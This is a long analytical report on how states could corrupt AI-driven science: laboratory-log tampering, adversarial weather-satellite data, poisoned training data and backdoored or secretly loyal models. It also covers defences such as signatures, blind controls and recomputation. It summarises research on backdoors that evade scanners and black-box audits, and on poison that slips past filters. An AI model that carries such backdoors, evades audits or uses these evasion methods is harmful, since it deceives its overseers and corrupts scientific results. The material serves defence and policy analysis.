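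Its advice to require agreement between independent instruments is more useful against sabotage. In one case it describes, an automated synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended molecule. The mass spectrometer could not distinguish the two, so the system continued and produced a complex mixture. Adding nuclear magnetic resonance, a different kind of measurement, made such a mistake less likely. An intruder would have to falsify the readings from both instruments and make them agree.

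*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a detailed record of everything that happens in the experimental loop. Each entry would link a proposed action to the observations behind it, the safety decision, the command and the device's reply. An investigator could then tell whether the model had proposed the wrong action, the safety software had blocked the action or the device had failed. The team has built the control software and a basic log, but most of the framework is still a design, and the team has not yet tested it on laboratory hardware.

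### What survives if an intruder controls the logs

The existing log in Zhang and colleagues' system would not be reliable evidence against a skilled intruder. The software only adds entries, but someone with administrator rights could rewrite the underlying database. The researchers acknowledge this and call for tighter access controls and storage that reveals tampering.

Safe-SDL proposes signing each log entry cryptographically and storing it where nobody can change it. This protects entries made before a break-in, but an intruder who controls the signing computer can make it sign false entries afterward. A log also cannot correct a false reading that comes from the instrument itself.

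AEGIS's camera does not depend on the laboratory's records, but it relies on the robot's own interface to signal when each step has finished and to relay the order to stop. An intruder who controlled that interface could make the camera examine the wrong moment or could ignore the order. The protocol check would be more secure if it ran on a separate computer, but it can't detect changes made to the commands afterwards.

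In *Arming IDS Researchers with a Robotic Arm Dataset*, Gujarati, Wattoo and colleagues describe a more independent arrangement, tried in a working chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. A separate computer, which needs no internet connection, sits between the main laboratory computer and the robots and records every command, adding an average delay of only about two milliseconds. An intruder who rewrote the main computer's log would therefore leave a mismatch between the two records.

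The same computer collects power readings from one robot arm 25 times a second. These reveal how fast the arm is moving and how much weight it is carrying, so they could show that a supposedly full vial was empty, but not what a full one contained. The arm's controller supplies the readings, so an intruder who had taken it over might be able to fake them. Three of the 25 runs the researchers supervised ended in collisions, and none involved an attack. They note that no databases of known attacks on such laboratories exist.

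### Attacks on robots and remote laboratories

Security researchers have carried out a complete attack on an automated PCR test, which copies a chosen piece of DNA until there is enough to detect. They used weaknesses in open-source robot software and in the standard test procedure to increase the rate of false positives or false negatives. This is direct evidence that an intruder can make a laboratory robot produce wrong biological results. Securing the software may not be enough if the procedure itself is easy to corrupt.

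Text can also mislead robots that use AI to interpret their surroundings. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes research in which misleading text in the environment changed the decisions of autonomous systems. The research did not involve laboratory robots, but a robot that identifies bottles by reading their labels might be vulnerable to a similar attack.

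In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet to a remote facility, which runs their experiments. *Safe-SDL* warns that this creates opportunities for unauthorised access and the insertion of false commands. Emerald Cloud Lab, one such facility, encrypts its communications, verifies its users and checks commands against the experiments they have authorised. These measures protect against outsiders but would not help if the facility's own staff, or a government with power over them, altered the results. A customer could test for such tampering by including samples whose properties it already knew, without telling the laboratory which they were.

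### False observations in weather forecasting

A state that supplies measurements can corrupt them without breaking into any system. Weather forecasters everywhere rely on nearly 100 satellites owned by different countries, some of them rivals. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested whether small changes to such data could alter the forecasts of GenCast, a Google AI model that was then the leading system of its kind.

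Forecasters merge their readings into a grid of the world's weather, which in this test had 65,160 points and more than 5 million values. GenCast uses the two latest grids to predict the next one, 12 hours ahead, then feeds its predictions back in to forecast later times. The researchers had the model's weights, so they could calculate which tiny changes to the grids would most affect the forecast two days later. They tried to create false forecasts of extreme wind, heat and rain at 100 populated places.

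On average, adding noise equal to about 0.08 per cent of the normal uncertainty in the grid pushed the forecast past the threshold for extreme wind or heat. For rain, less than 0.05 per cent was enough. At the limit of 0.25 per cent, the noise raised forecast wind speeds by 111 kilometres an hour and temperatures by 24.6°C.

Imgrund and colleagues limited the size of their changes to the measurements, not the number of values they changed. Their figure of less than 0.1 per cent is therefore better understood as an amount of noise than as the share of measurements changed, which is how they describe it. They consider this limit cautious because an average satellite accounts for more than 1 per cent of the error in the observations.

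The attacks could also hide real disasters. Small changes removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan from a forecast for South Asia and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. The attempt to hide the 2006 European heat wave went too far, producing a forecast of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea that a forecaster would surely have questioned. A statistical test that assumed perfect knowledge of the normal noise detected about 3 per cent of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2 per cent of those on rain.

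A real attack would be harder. The researchers changed the merged grid directly, whereas a satellite operator controls only its own readings, which forecasters blend with everyone else's. Forecasters also update their predictions constantly, so the operator would have to keep up the deception until people acted on it. The attacker would also need the model's weights, which are public for many leading weather models but may not stay public.

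A satellite operator could still share false readings and keep the true ones for its own forecasts, an advantage that someone who posts a false dataset lacks. Its allies would get the false readings too, unless it warned them. Forecasters could compare the AI's predictions with those of a traditional physics-based model. Imgrund and colleagues point out that checking only forecasts of extreme weather would miss a storm that the false readings had hidden, and that a disagreement might just mean the AI made the correct forecast first. Comparing the two models every time would at least show forecasters where to look.

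### What corrupted experiments cost

The most immediate harm is wasted work. Automata (2026), a company that sells laboratory automation, warns that errors in an overnight cell-culture run could ruin the experiment and set a laboratory back by months.

The later consequences depend on the direction of the error. If tampering makes a bad candidate look good, the next stage of testing will probably expose it, but that stage may be expensive. For a drug, it could be a trial in which patients take something that does not work. If tampering makes a good candidate look bad, no one records the loss.

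A laboratory can look for such losses by retesting some of its rejected recipes on a different instrument. If an intruder had lowered the readings for 10 of 100 rejected recipes, retesting 10 of the 100 at random would have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one of the affected recipes. At the hydrogen-catalyst platform's speed, this would take about 25 hours, which seems reasonable after a campaign of 300 hours.

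Some errors are dangerous as well as expensive. A design based on a false strength or temperature limit could fail in use. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, warn that faults can also spread through an automated laboratory and cause spills, damage and unexpected robot movements. They had people fix simulated faults remotely by steering a robot arm while watching through a camera on its wrist. Human judgement is a valuable check, but an intruder who controlled the video could mislead the operator.

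A laboratory that discovers tampering also has to work out which results it can still trust. The REDCap intruders were active for about 26 months. In that time, a platform that tested a recipe every two and a half hours continuously would produce about 7,600 results. If the logs were unreliable and the laboratory had kept no samples, repeating every experiment on the same equipment would take another 26 months. Anyone who had trained a model on those results would have to decide whether to retrain it.

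## Technical defences and how they fare against a state

A laboratory that digitally signed its records before a break-in can find out in minutes which ones the intruder changed. Most other technical defences address the harder problem of whether a record was true in the first place.

### Hashes and signatures

An intruder who can replace a dataset on a server can usually also replace the cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, listed beside it. A digital signature removes that weakness because the contributor makes it from the file with a secret key, which an intruder would need to sign an altered version. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

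These tools are the core of the main government guidance on the subject, *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with two other American agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises data owners to sign the original version of a dataset, have each person who revises it sign the revision, and record every change in a ledger that accepts only additions. It advises users to check a file's hash when they download it and to discard the file if the check fails. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), addresses defence contractors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators, but research repositories could follow most of the advice too.

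Signatures would expose edits made to a database after its release. They would do much less against intruders like UNC6508, who had researchers' passwords, because a server that signs whatever a logged-in researcher saves would also sign the intruder's edits. A state could also steal the secret key, recruit the person who holds it, or falsify a reading before anyone signs it. The agencies acknowledge part of this problem, noting that content credentials (signed records of a file's origin and edits) do not let a reader determine whether the content is "true".

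Hershkovitz (2026) likewise notes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), that cryptographic checks assume a trustworthy source. These checks also struggle with large volumes of real-time data and can conflict with privacy laws that require deletion. In a clinical trial, for example, a patient may have a right to be forgotten, but records cannot be deleted from a ledger that accepts only additions. The strongest arrangement is for the instrument to sign each reading as it takes it. An attacker then has to tamper with the instrument or the sample, which a state might do through a supplier or a member of staff but could not do with a stolen account alone.

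### Frozen versions and training logs

A frozen version is a dated copy of a dataset that nobody can edit. It lets a laboratory repeat an old analysis on the same data and compare releases to find changes. The laboratory has to keep these copies for a long time. UNC6508 was active at one institution for about 26 months, so an institution that kept each monthly copy for only a year would have had none left from before the break-in.

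Comparing versions is also laborious when a database has many legitimate changes. Suppose a new release corrects 20,000 records and an attacker has altered another 250. The comparison produces 20,250 changes, of which only 1.2 per cent are malicious. Signed revisions would reduce the work by showing whose key approved each change.

The agencies' advice on monitoring could mislead defenders facing a patient attacker. They suggest that slow changes in a system's data or performance are more likely to be natural drift, and that abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. This is probably right for most attackers, but Hershkovitz warns that some exploit the resemblance between slow tampering and drift. A state could alter a few records a month for several years. Comparing today's database with a copy from three years ago would reveal the total change.

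*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, applies the same idea to everything a model learns from. It addresses a more extreme danger than bad science, which is that someone could secretly train a powerful AI system to serve them and help them seize power. Under its "Plan A", an AI company prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, audits the finished model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. The company can then filter the data before training and consult the record during the audit. "Plan B" omits the record. "Plan C" also omits the protection against swapping, and according to the note, leading AI companies are probably in this position now.

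If somebody discovers false entries in a protein database, scientists could use a complete record to identify the models that learned from them and need retraining. The record would not reveal which entries are false, because it would list false entries in the same way as genuine ones.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend building such a record with write-once storage, copies in separate places, regular re-hashing, approval by several people for any change, and a log of every transformation. They would also like a snapshot of the model at each training step, but expect this to need too much storage.

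Banerjee and Aarne propose regularly comparing the hash of a model in use with that of the approved version, ideally through a separate hardware channel. This would narrow the "integrity gap" that Eclypsium described. They admit that many of their measures slow work down, which discourages companies from adopting them. A small laboratory could at least afford to keep a write-once copy in another building.

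### Filtering and the base-rate problem

Filters use statistics or a language model's judgement to flag records that seem out of place. Suppose a database of a million records contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the clean records.

| | Records | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | about 247.5 |
| Clean | 999,750 | about 9,997.5 |
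| Total | 1,000,000 | about 10,245 |

Only about 2.4 per cent of the flags are real. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 850 hours.

A developer could skip the checking and delete everything the filter flags. That would remove 1 per cent of the clean data and leave two or three poisoned records, far too few for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested. The false flags may not matter much for a large text model, but they matter more in science, where the odd-looking records include rare mutations and unusually good catalysts. Hershkovitz warns that aggressive filtering can remove rare but valid data, and *SAGE* (2026) reports that filters without verified examples tend to discard a lot of clean data.

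*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the base-rate effect in an experiment. A language model rated 100 conversations from each of several training sets for signs of poisoning. When 12.5 per cent of the data were poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were in fact poisoned. At 6.25 per cent it was three of five, and at 3.125 per cent one of three. The number of false alarms stayed at two while the number of real cases fell.

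These counts are tiny, but they imply that the model caught roughly 40 per cent of the poisoned conversations and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the clean ones. At those rates, if 250 records in a million were poisoned, only about one flag in 200 would be correct. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flag is enough to trigger an investigation, which is reasonable when one flag in three is correct but hard to justify at this much lower rate.

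An attacker can also respond to a filter by planting more poison. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that an attacker facing a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text would have to plant 1,000 times as much, which would still be only 0.00029 per cent of the text they assume a very large model would need. In the speech-command system tested in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), removing 99 per cent of the poison left 54 examples, and a few dozen were enough to raise the attack's success rate sharply.

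This argument is weaker for scientific databases, which are much smaller than the web. To get 250 records past a filter that catches 99 per cent, an attacker would have to submit 25,000, and somebody would probably notice that many in a database of a million records. But that figure applies only if every forgery has the same 1 per cent chance of getting through. A state that could run the filter privately would submit only forgeries that had passed, so it might need just 250.

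Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Transfer* how badly filtering can fail. They instructed a model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, while it gave short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject, but other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. The main filters flagged less than 6 per cent of the poisoned answers, about the same rate as for clean ones. Telling the filtering model exactly how the attack worked hardly helped. Having another model rewrite every answer often weakened the effect but did not reliably stop it.

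No single answer in those datasets was false, so a filter had little to find. *TraceGuard* (2026) makes a related criticism of filters for image datasets, which check records one at a time even though the poison works through the combined effect of many records.

However, a few hundred such records in a large public database would probably have no effect, because the attack's success depended on the poisoned share and nearly all the datasets were entirely poisoned. The attack also changed a model's preferences, not its knowledge of any measurement. A laboratory would be most exposed if it trained a model on a dataset written entirely by a single supplier's AI.

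Laboratories have an advantage over most developers because they can verify data by experiment. Some filters compare new data with verified examples, and *SAGE* lists methods that need from 100 to 10,000 of them. One method's accuracy fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified examples shrank towards 0.5 per cent of the data. A company that collects text from the web has no easy way to verify it, but the catalyst group could measure 100 recipes itself in about 250 hours at the hydrogen-catalyst platform's speed.

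### Diluting or dividing the training data

The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned records. This should help against false labels, but it would do little against a backdoor unless the added records also contained the trigger.

Dividing the data may work better. Hershkovitz describes training several models on different parts of a dataset and combining their outputs by vote. If 250 poisoned records are scattered evenly over ten parts, each model trains on about 25, and Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed even with 100. An attacker would need about 2,500 records to give every model 250. However, each model learns from only a tenth of the data. That would be a serious loss for a large language model, but a laboratory training a small model on plentiful simulation results might accept it.

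### Testing a model for backdoors

A laboratory that downloads a model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it has to examine the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced a scanner for models with public weights. It generates text from the model to try to draw out memorised poisoned data, then looks for recurring strings and tests them as triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

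The result is good, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 23 per cent. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's sampling approach on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, and only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with it. A chemical identifier used as a trigger should be easier to find because it is a fixed string, but it would also appear in harmless text the model had memorised.

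*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents another method, which searches the weights for the trigger without running the model. When Khilar tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked, it failed on all 16 of the adapted models, and one version of the adaptation left the backdoor working every time. A state would presumably study any published scanner in the same way.

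Questioning the model is simpler but seems to find even less. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that favoured one politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to produce it. Five standard questioning techniques never found it unless the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, and even then the best result was 17 per cent. The techniques mostly missed this narrow loyalty, although Forethought's note had suggested four months earlier that tests of this kind could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. They may still catch a loyalty that is always active.

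Unlike those auditors, a laboratory knows which compounds or genes it will ask the model about. It can test the model on questions about them that it has already answered by experiment. It should use unpublished measurements, since a supplier who wanted to pass the test could make sure the model got the published ones right.

If a test finds a backdoor, removing it is difficult. Hershkovitz considers retraining on verified data the most reliable remedy, because methods that try to make a model forget particular records often leave some of the records' influence behind. For future research, Forethought suggests the cruder approach of training several known backdoors into the model, training them out again, and seeing whether the unknown one disappears too.

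### Independent recomputation

Repeating a calculation can expose tampering even if nobody knows how the tampering works. It helps less if one intrusion could corrupt both calculations.

Suppose a check misses tampering 10 per cent of the time. Two checks that fail independently will both miss it 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of each check's failures happen because one intrusion has corrupted every check on the network. Let c be the probability of such an intrusion, here 5 per cent, and r the probability that a check misses the tampering for its own reasons when there has been no such intrusion. The probability that both checks miss it is

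c + (1 − c)r²

Suppose two checks on the same network each fail 10 per cent of the time. This includes a 5 per cent chance that an intruder defeats both at once, and their other failures are independent. Both checks then fail about 5.3 per cent of the time, five times as often as the 1 per cent obtained by multiplying their failure rates. A third such check on the same network reduces this only to 5.0 per cent. Moving the second check to a system the intruder cannot reach brings it down to about 1 per cent, even if that check is no better than the first.

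Keeping checks separate therefore matters more than adding more of them, which is why fast16's ability to spread through a facility was so useful to its makers. The agencies' advice to accept a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites has the same problem, because twenty sites that copied one source provide only one check.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use them to check one another's work. An attacker would then have to compromise two companies, which is much harder than compromising one, unless both trained on the same poisoned database.

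Even a separate computer will confirm a false result if it starts from the same false data. Small alterations may also go unnoticed, because two different simulation programs rarely agree exactly. If they normally differ by 3 per cent, an alteration of 2 per cent will look like ordinary disagreement. An alteration that small would be harmless in most studies, but it could reverse the ranking of two close candidates.

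Repeating every calculation doubles the computing bill, so most groups would repeat only a sample. If an intruder has altered 20 of 1,000 simulations, repeating 100 at random has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the intruder altered only the one simulation that mattered, the chance is 10 per cent. A group should therefore always repeat the calculations its decision depends on, and a random sample of the others.

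### Control samples and blind replication

The laboratory equivalent of recomputation starts with control samples, whose properties the laboratory already knows. Scientists use these samples to detect drifting instruments, but they can also reveal tampering. If a single reading is typically off by 2 per cent, an alteration of 1 per cent is invisible in any one control. The average of 20 controls is typically off by only about 0.45 per cent, so the same alteration would probably be noticeable. On the hydrogen-catalyst platform, 20 controls would add about 50 hours to a 300-hour campaign.

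An intruder who altered readings selectively would be harder to catch. If the intruder altered a random 5 per cent of readings, a set of 20 controls would have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one altered reading. If the intruder altered only the readings for nickel-rich recipes, controls without nickel would not expose the tampering. Some controls should therefore resemble the candidates the laboratory cares about most.

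The controls also have to be blind, meaning that nobody operating the system can tell which samples are controls. If the laboratory's software holds the list, an intruder can leave the control readings unaltered. The laboratory could label the bottles with random codes and keep the key on paper. Banerjee and Aarne propose a similar test for data filters, in which the defender plants records known to be malicious and checks whether the filter still catches them. That test also fails if the intruder knows which records were planted.

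Forethought, like Banerjee and Aarne, suggests keeping the details of filters or audits secret so that attackers cannot test attacks against them. This conflicts with the expectation that scientists disclose their methods. But a laboratory can publish its whole procedure, including, for example, that it uses 20 hidden controls, and conceal from a state attacker only which samples those are until the experiment is over.

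In blind replication, a second laboratory repeats the work without knowing what result to expect. It should remeasure some of the original samples to catch false readings, and make new samples from the written recipe to catch alterations to the recipe. It should test some rejected recipes as well as the selected ones. To defeat this check, a state would have to corrupt both laboratories' results in the same direction or swap the samples in transit.

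Replication by another laboratory is probably the hardest defence to defeat, because it does not rely on the first laboratory's computers. It is also the slowest, and a failed replication is weak evidence of sabotage, since honest experiments often fail to replicate too. Some observations cannot be repeated. Forecasters cannot measure past weather again, for example, so they have to rely on several instruments having measured it at the time.

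### The defences at each stage

Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning. The primer soundly recommends combining four layers, which keep bad data out, make training less sensitive to it, monitor for what gets through, and repair the damage. But these layers can share a weakness. One administrator's account may control the database, the filter and the log, and Hershkovitz warns that privileged insiders can bypass every technical safeguard. A laboratory that can afford only a few defences should choose ones that do not depend on the same people and passwords.

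| Stage of research | Best available defence | Evidence for it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing public data | Provenance audit of a signed, frozen version | No audited run in 150 reported false results without a caveat | Only ten forgeries tested, none designed to pass the audit |
| Searching the literature | Checking important claims against sources outside the agent's collection | Mostly indirect: second agents that searched the same collection often missed the falsehood | Outside sources may repeat the same false paper |
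| Training or downloading a model | Complete log of training data, a backdoor scan and questions from the laboratory's own unpublished results | Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models | Attackers can adapt to known scanners, and suppliers may not share their logs |
| Running simulations | Recomputation on a separate system, including a random sample of rejected candidates | fast16 needed to infect neighbouring computers to defeat simpler cross-checks | Both calculations may use the same false data or library |
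| Running automated experiments | Blind controls, then replication in another laboratory | Long use against honest error, but little testing against intruders | Slow, costly and impossible for events that happen once |
| Publishing results | Signed data and logs, with copies held outside the laboratory | Signatures reliably reveal later changes | No protection against data falsified before signing |

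## What governments and research institutions can do

Laboratories can sign their own data and rerun their own simulations, but funders, journals, repositories and governments decide who may add records to a public database, who pays for checking them, and how to respond to a government that falsifies them. These institutions' rules on research security mostly aim to prevent theft, but a rule that makes data harder to steal can also make false data harder to notice.

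### Open data and controlled access

The best argument for open repositories is that more people can check the data. If each user of a dataset had, for illustration, an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing a false value, the chance that at least one user noticed it would be 95 per cent with 300 users but only 18 per cent with 20 approved users. Open data also lets other groups repeat an analysis, and copies held elsewhere show what a database contained before an intruder edited it. Much scientific progress also depends on shared data. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, cites the Nobel laureate David Baker, who credits much of his success in protein design to the quality of biology's databases.

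But 300 users help only if they look closely and report what they find. More than a hundred studies used the stroke and diabetes tables on Kaggle even though the tables had obvious flaws. Research agents may be worse, because 300 runs of the same agent share the same blind spots. An agent that does notice a problem usually mentions it only in its user's report, so the repository's maintainers never find out. Repositories could accept error reports directly from agents, although an attacker could then flood them with complaints about genuine data.

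There is also a good case for controlling access to data. A state that cannot download a genuine dataset will struggle to make a convincing altered copy or to work out which changes would escape notice. Some data, such as patient records, need protection anyway. Gyevnár and colleagues used both open and controlled access in their study. They published their code, prompts and provenance audit, but put the falsified datasets behind a password and share them only on request.

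Much of the disagreement goes away once permission to read data is separated from permission to add or change them.

| Attack | Anyone can read | Only vetted people can add or change data | Only approved people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy posted on another site | Anyone can compare it with the original | Helps only if agents ignore unvetted sites | Harder to forge, but also harder to check |
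| False records sent to a shared database | More users might notice | Stops strangers, but not recruited insiders | Fewer users might notice |
| Records edited with a stolen password | Outside copies reveal the change | Little help | Fewer outside copies exist |
| Theft | No protection | No protection | Stops outsiders without a stolen password |

For most scientific data, letting anyone read but only vetted contributors write is therefore the better choice. The main drawback is that vetting may shut out honest scientists from little-known institutions. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest certificates from trusted third parties, because stars, downloads and citations will become less informative as AI systems produce more of them. A state could pressure a certifier in its territory, so important datasets might need certificates from organisations in several unrelated countries.

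### The Turing Institute's advice to British universities

In April 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* with academics from Cardiff University. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*, the report names China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the greatest state threats to academic AI research. The report also describes a conflict between security and academic freedom. Journals often reject papers that withhold data or code, and the institute argues that such practices "embed an inherent vulnerability in academic culture".

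The government's security guidance is not binding and researchers have little incentive to follow it, so several of the 13 recommendations concern money. Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) lists UKRI (the main public research funder) grants for security work and more money for the government team that advises academics on foreign partners. Universities would have to train new staff and postgraduate researchers in security to qualify for grants. The government would give regular guidance on which foreign institutions are high-risk. Infosecurity Magazine also lists a shared record of checks on partners, committees to help researchers identify risks, and case studies of threats that the authorities have stopped. Digital Watch's *Turing Institute urges stronger AI research security* mentions standard risk reviews before publication.

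These measures mostly target espionage and risky partnerships. Training and partner checks would also make it harder for a state to get someone into a laboratory role with permission to change data. A review before publication would do little against corrupted research, since it considers how an adversary might use a result, not whether the result is true.

The institute recommends that the government work with journals to reduce their bias towards publicly available research. Withholding data leaves spies less to steal, but it could also make corruption harder to detect, because other scientists have less to check. Journals could limit the damage by requiring authors to deposit withheld data in an independent archive, where reviewers and later investigators could examine them.

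### National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The United States is connecting its national laboratories to more outside organisations. Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 for the laboratories to develop AI models with industry, and the administration has proposed an "American Science Cloud" to share scientific data among government, universities and companies. CSIS warns that each new partner or cloud connection gives intruders another way in, and that intruders will turn to weaker partners as the laboratories strengthen their own defences. If each partner independently had a 2 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year, the yearly chance of at least one break-in would be about 10 per cent with five partners and 55 per cent with 40.

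CSIS mainly worries about theft, but the arrangement it describes could also spread false data. AI helps design simulations, the laboratories' supercomputers run them, and the results train the next AI models. An intruder at one partner could corrupt that cycle if the partner had permission to change shared data. Many partners only need to read the data, so the laboratories could withhold that permission from them with little disruption.

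Classified nuclear weapons systems are on closed networks, but AI work often takes place in less restricted computing environments around them. CSIS points out that an intruder looking for commercial secrets there might appear to be spying on nuclear systems and provoke a much stronger response. It urges Congress to renew a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats, and to treat leading AI companies as critical infrastructure. It also recommends strict identity checks for anyone joining the science cloud, and wants the most sensitive data kept inside the laboratories.

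The main US programme for AI-driven science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the Department of Energy to combine federal datasets, supercomputers, AI agents and tools for automated experiments on one platform. The platform must meet federal standards for cybersecurity and supply-chain security. The department had until 24 March 2026 to choose the first datasets and models, arrange to track their provenance, and plan how to add data securely from universities, companies and other agencies. It must also vet outside users and set strict rules for their access. LawAI, an AI law research organisation, notes that the order does not refer to any new or existing regulations, so a lot depends on how the department interprets these conditions.

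The order never mentions corrupted data. Vetting keeps some hostile people out, but an approved university can unknowingly contribute a dataset falsified years ago. Provenance tracking is the most useful provision here because it gives investigators a record of where the data came from. The department must also report every year on the platform's use, partnerships and scientific results. The president could ask it to include how many datasets it withdrew and how often independent recomputation gave a different answer.

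Other governments have addressed tampering more directly, though not specifically for AI-driven science. China's 2018 measures on scientific data required data centres to protect against tampering as well as leaks, and to keep copies of important data at another site. The European Union's AI Act requires measures against data poisoning in high-risk AI systems, but exempts AI developed solely for scientific research.

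### Who could pay for checking databases

In the earlier example of a million-record database, checking the flagged entries would take one curator about 850 hours, or roughly half a year of work. A national research funder could easily pay for that, but a repository run by volunteers could not.

Charging contributors would be a mistake. A state would willingly pay the fee, while a poor laboratory with good data might not share them. Charging AI companies for bulk downloads seems fairer, since they profit from the data, but it would encourage people to use free copies from other sites, some of which might have been altered.

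Public money avoids both problems. But scientists everywhere use the large databases, so each government has a reason to let another pay for them. A database that relies on one government is also vulnerable to that government's budget cuts. A fund supported by several governments would be steadier, and AI companies could contribute to it without controlling which records the curators check.

Better tools could lower the cost of checking data. Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* reports that a review of more than 9,100 sources listed methods for verifying data integrity among five areas needing more research. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will pay for enough work on AI integrity, and recommend new US government programmes on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems. None of these programmes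 would directly check a scientific database, so that work would need separate funding.

### Reporting corrupted data and tracing their effects

Someone who finds a corrupted dataset should tell the repository first, because it can suspend the file within minutes. The repository should keep the corrupted version and its access logs as evidence, out of public reach, and then alert the journals and AI developers that have used the data. Investigators might want to keep quiet for a while so that the intruder does not destroy evidence, so the repository could suspend the file immediately with a neutral notice and explain why later. If scientists download a dataset 40 times a day, leaving it available for two weeks would allow another 560 downloads.

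ODNI (2025), the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, tells American institutions to report suspected foreign interference to the FBI, or to a defence counterintelligence agency if they are cleared for classified work. But a chemist who finds one odd value normally has no reason to contact either. Repositories should therefore record errors in a form that investigators can search, since reports from several laboratories may reveal a pattern even if each is unremarkable alone.

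Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where leading AI developers and national security agencies would share information about threats. Universities and repositories would also need to take part, or the centre might learn that a model was behaving strangely but not which database caused it.

Tracing the effects of a poisoned dataset is much easier if every version of a dataset has a permanent identifier and a cryptographic hash, and every paper and model lists the versions it used. Repositories could then publish a list of withdrawn versions for research agents to check before starting an analysis. Nobody would have to record who downloaded what, and such a record would show a spy what each laboratory was working on. But changing a single character gives a file a new hash, so the list would miss an altered copy posted elsewhere unless agents also compared the contents.

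Once the affected papers are known, their authors can repeat the analysis without the false records. If a paper's conclusion still holds, it needs only a correction. Journals would have to act faster than they did over the stroke and diabetes tables.

Models are harder to deal with because retraining is expensive and the developer may not know which data a model learned from. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company discovering in the late 2020s that China had planted a backdoor in its coding agent nine months earlier. In their scenario, nobody can tell which code is safe, so government and industry have to rewrite years of software. A laboratory that recorded which model produced each result could at least limit its checks to the results from the affected model.

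### The American case for covert poisoning

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* that the United States should poison its adversaries' military AI in peacetime. Conti proposes doing this under US covert action law, which requires the president to formally approve an operation and notify Congress. Conti suggests that the most effective method may be to use a human agent with access to a foreign laboratory, university, contractor or data repository.

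Conti would apply three principles from the law of war, while acknowledging that they are not binding in peacetime. Planners would target only systems with a military purpose, avoid excessive harm to civilians and act only if they expected a concrete military advantage. Conti also admits that poisoning could reduce trust in AI around the world, and that an adversary could blame the United States if a corrupted system killed civilians.

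The proposed methods make the first principle hard to follow, because universities and repositories also serve civilian science. Conti recommends triggers that work only in military situations, which would reduce the risk from a backdoor but would not help if the poison was a false measurement. Approval under American law does not make an operation lawful under international law.

### How international law applies to civilian research

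Most corruption of research would take place in peacetime. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* argues that data poisoning, which happens mainly in peacetime, exposes a growing mismatch between how states compete and how international law is organised. The most relevant peacetime rules concern sovereignty and intervention.

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory and affairs. Thailand holds that sovereignty applies fully in cyberspace and that an operation can be unlawful without amounting to a use of force, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. Other approaches require an operation's effects to reach some threshold. Changing two patients' results in a clinical trial might fall below such a threshold, because the server would keep working. An article in Lawfare suggests that states may come to prefer a rule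 against any unauthorised access as they start to treat training data as a national security asset. States have resisted such strong protection in the past because it would also restrict their own operations.

Even that rule could miss indirect data poisoning, which involves no unauthorised access.

The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* explains that a state breaks the rule against intervention only if it uses coercion and aims it at matters the other state is entitled to decide for itself. Approving medicines is plausibly such a matter. A foreign government that falsified a trial to make a regulator reject a vaccine would take away part of the regulator's choice, but lawyers could dispute whether deception counts as coercion. The case that the rule was broken would be weaker still if the target were a private university that abandoned a good catalyst because of a false reading.

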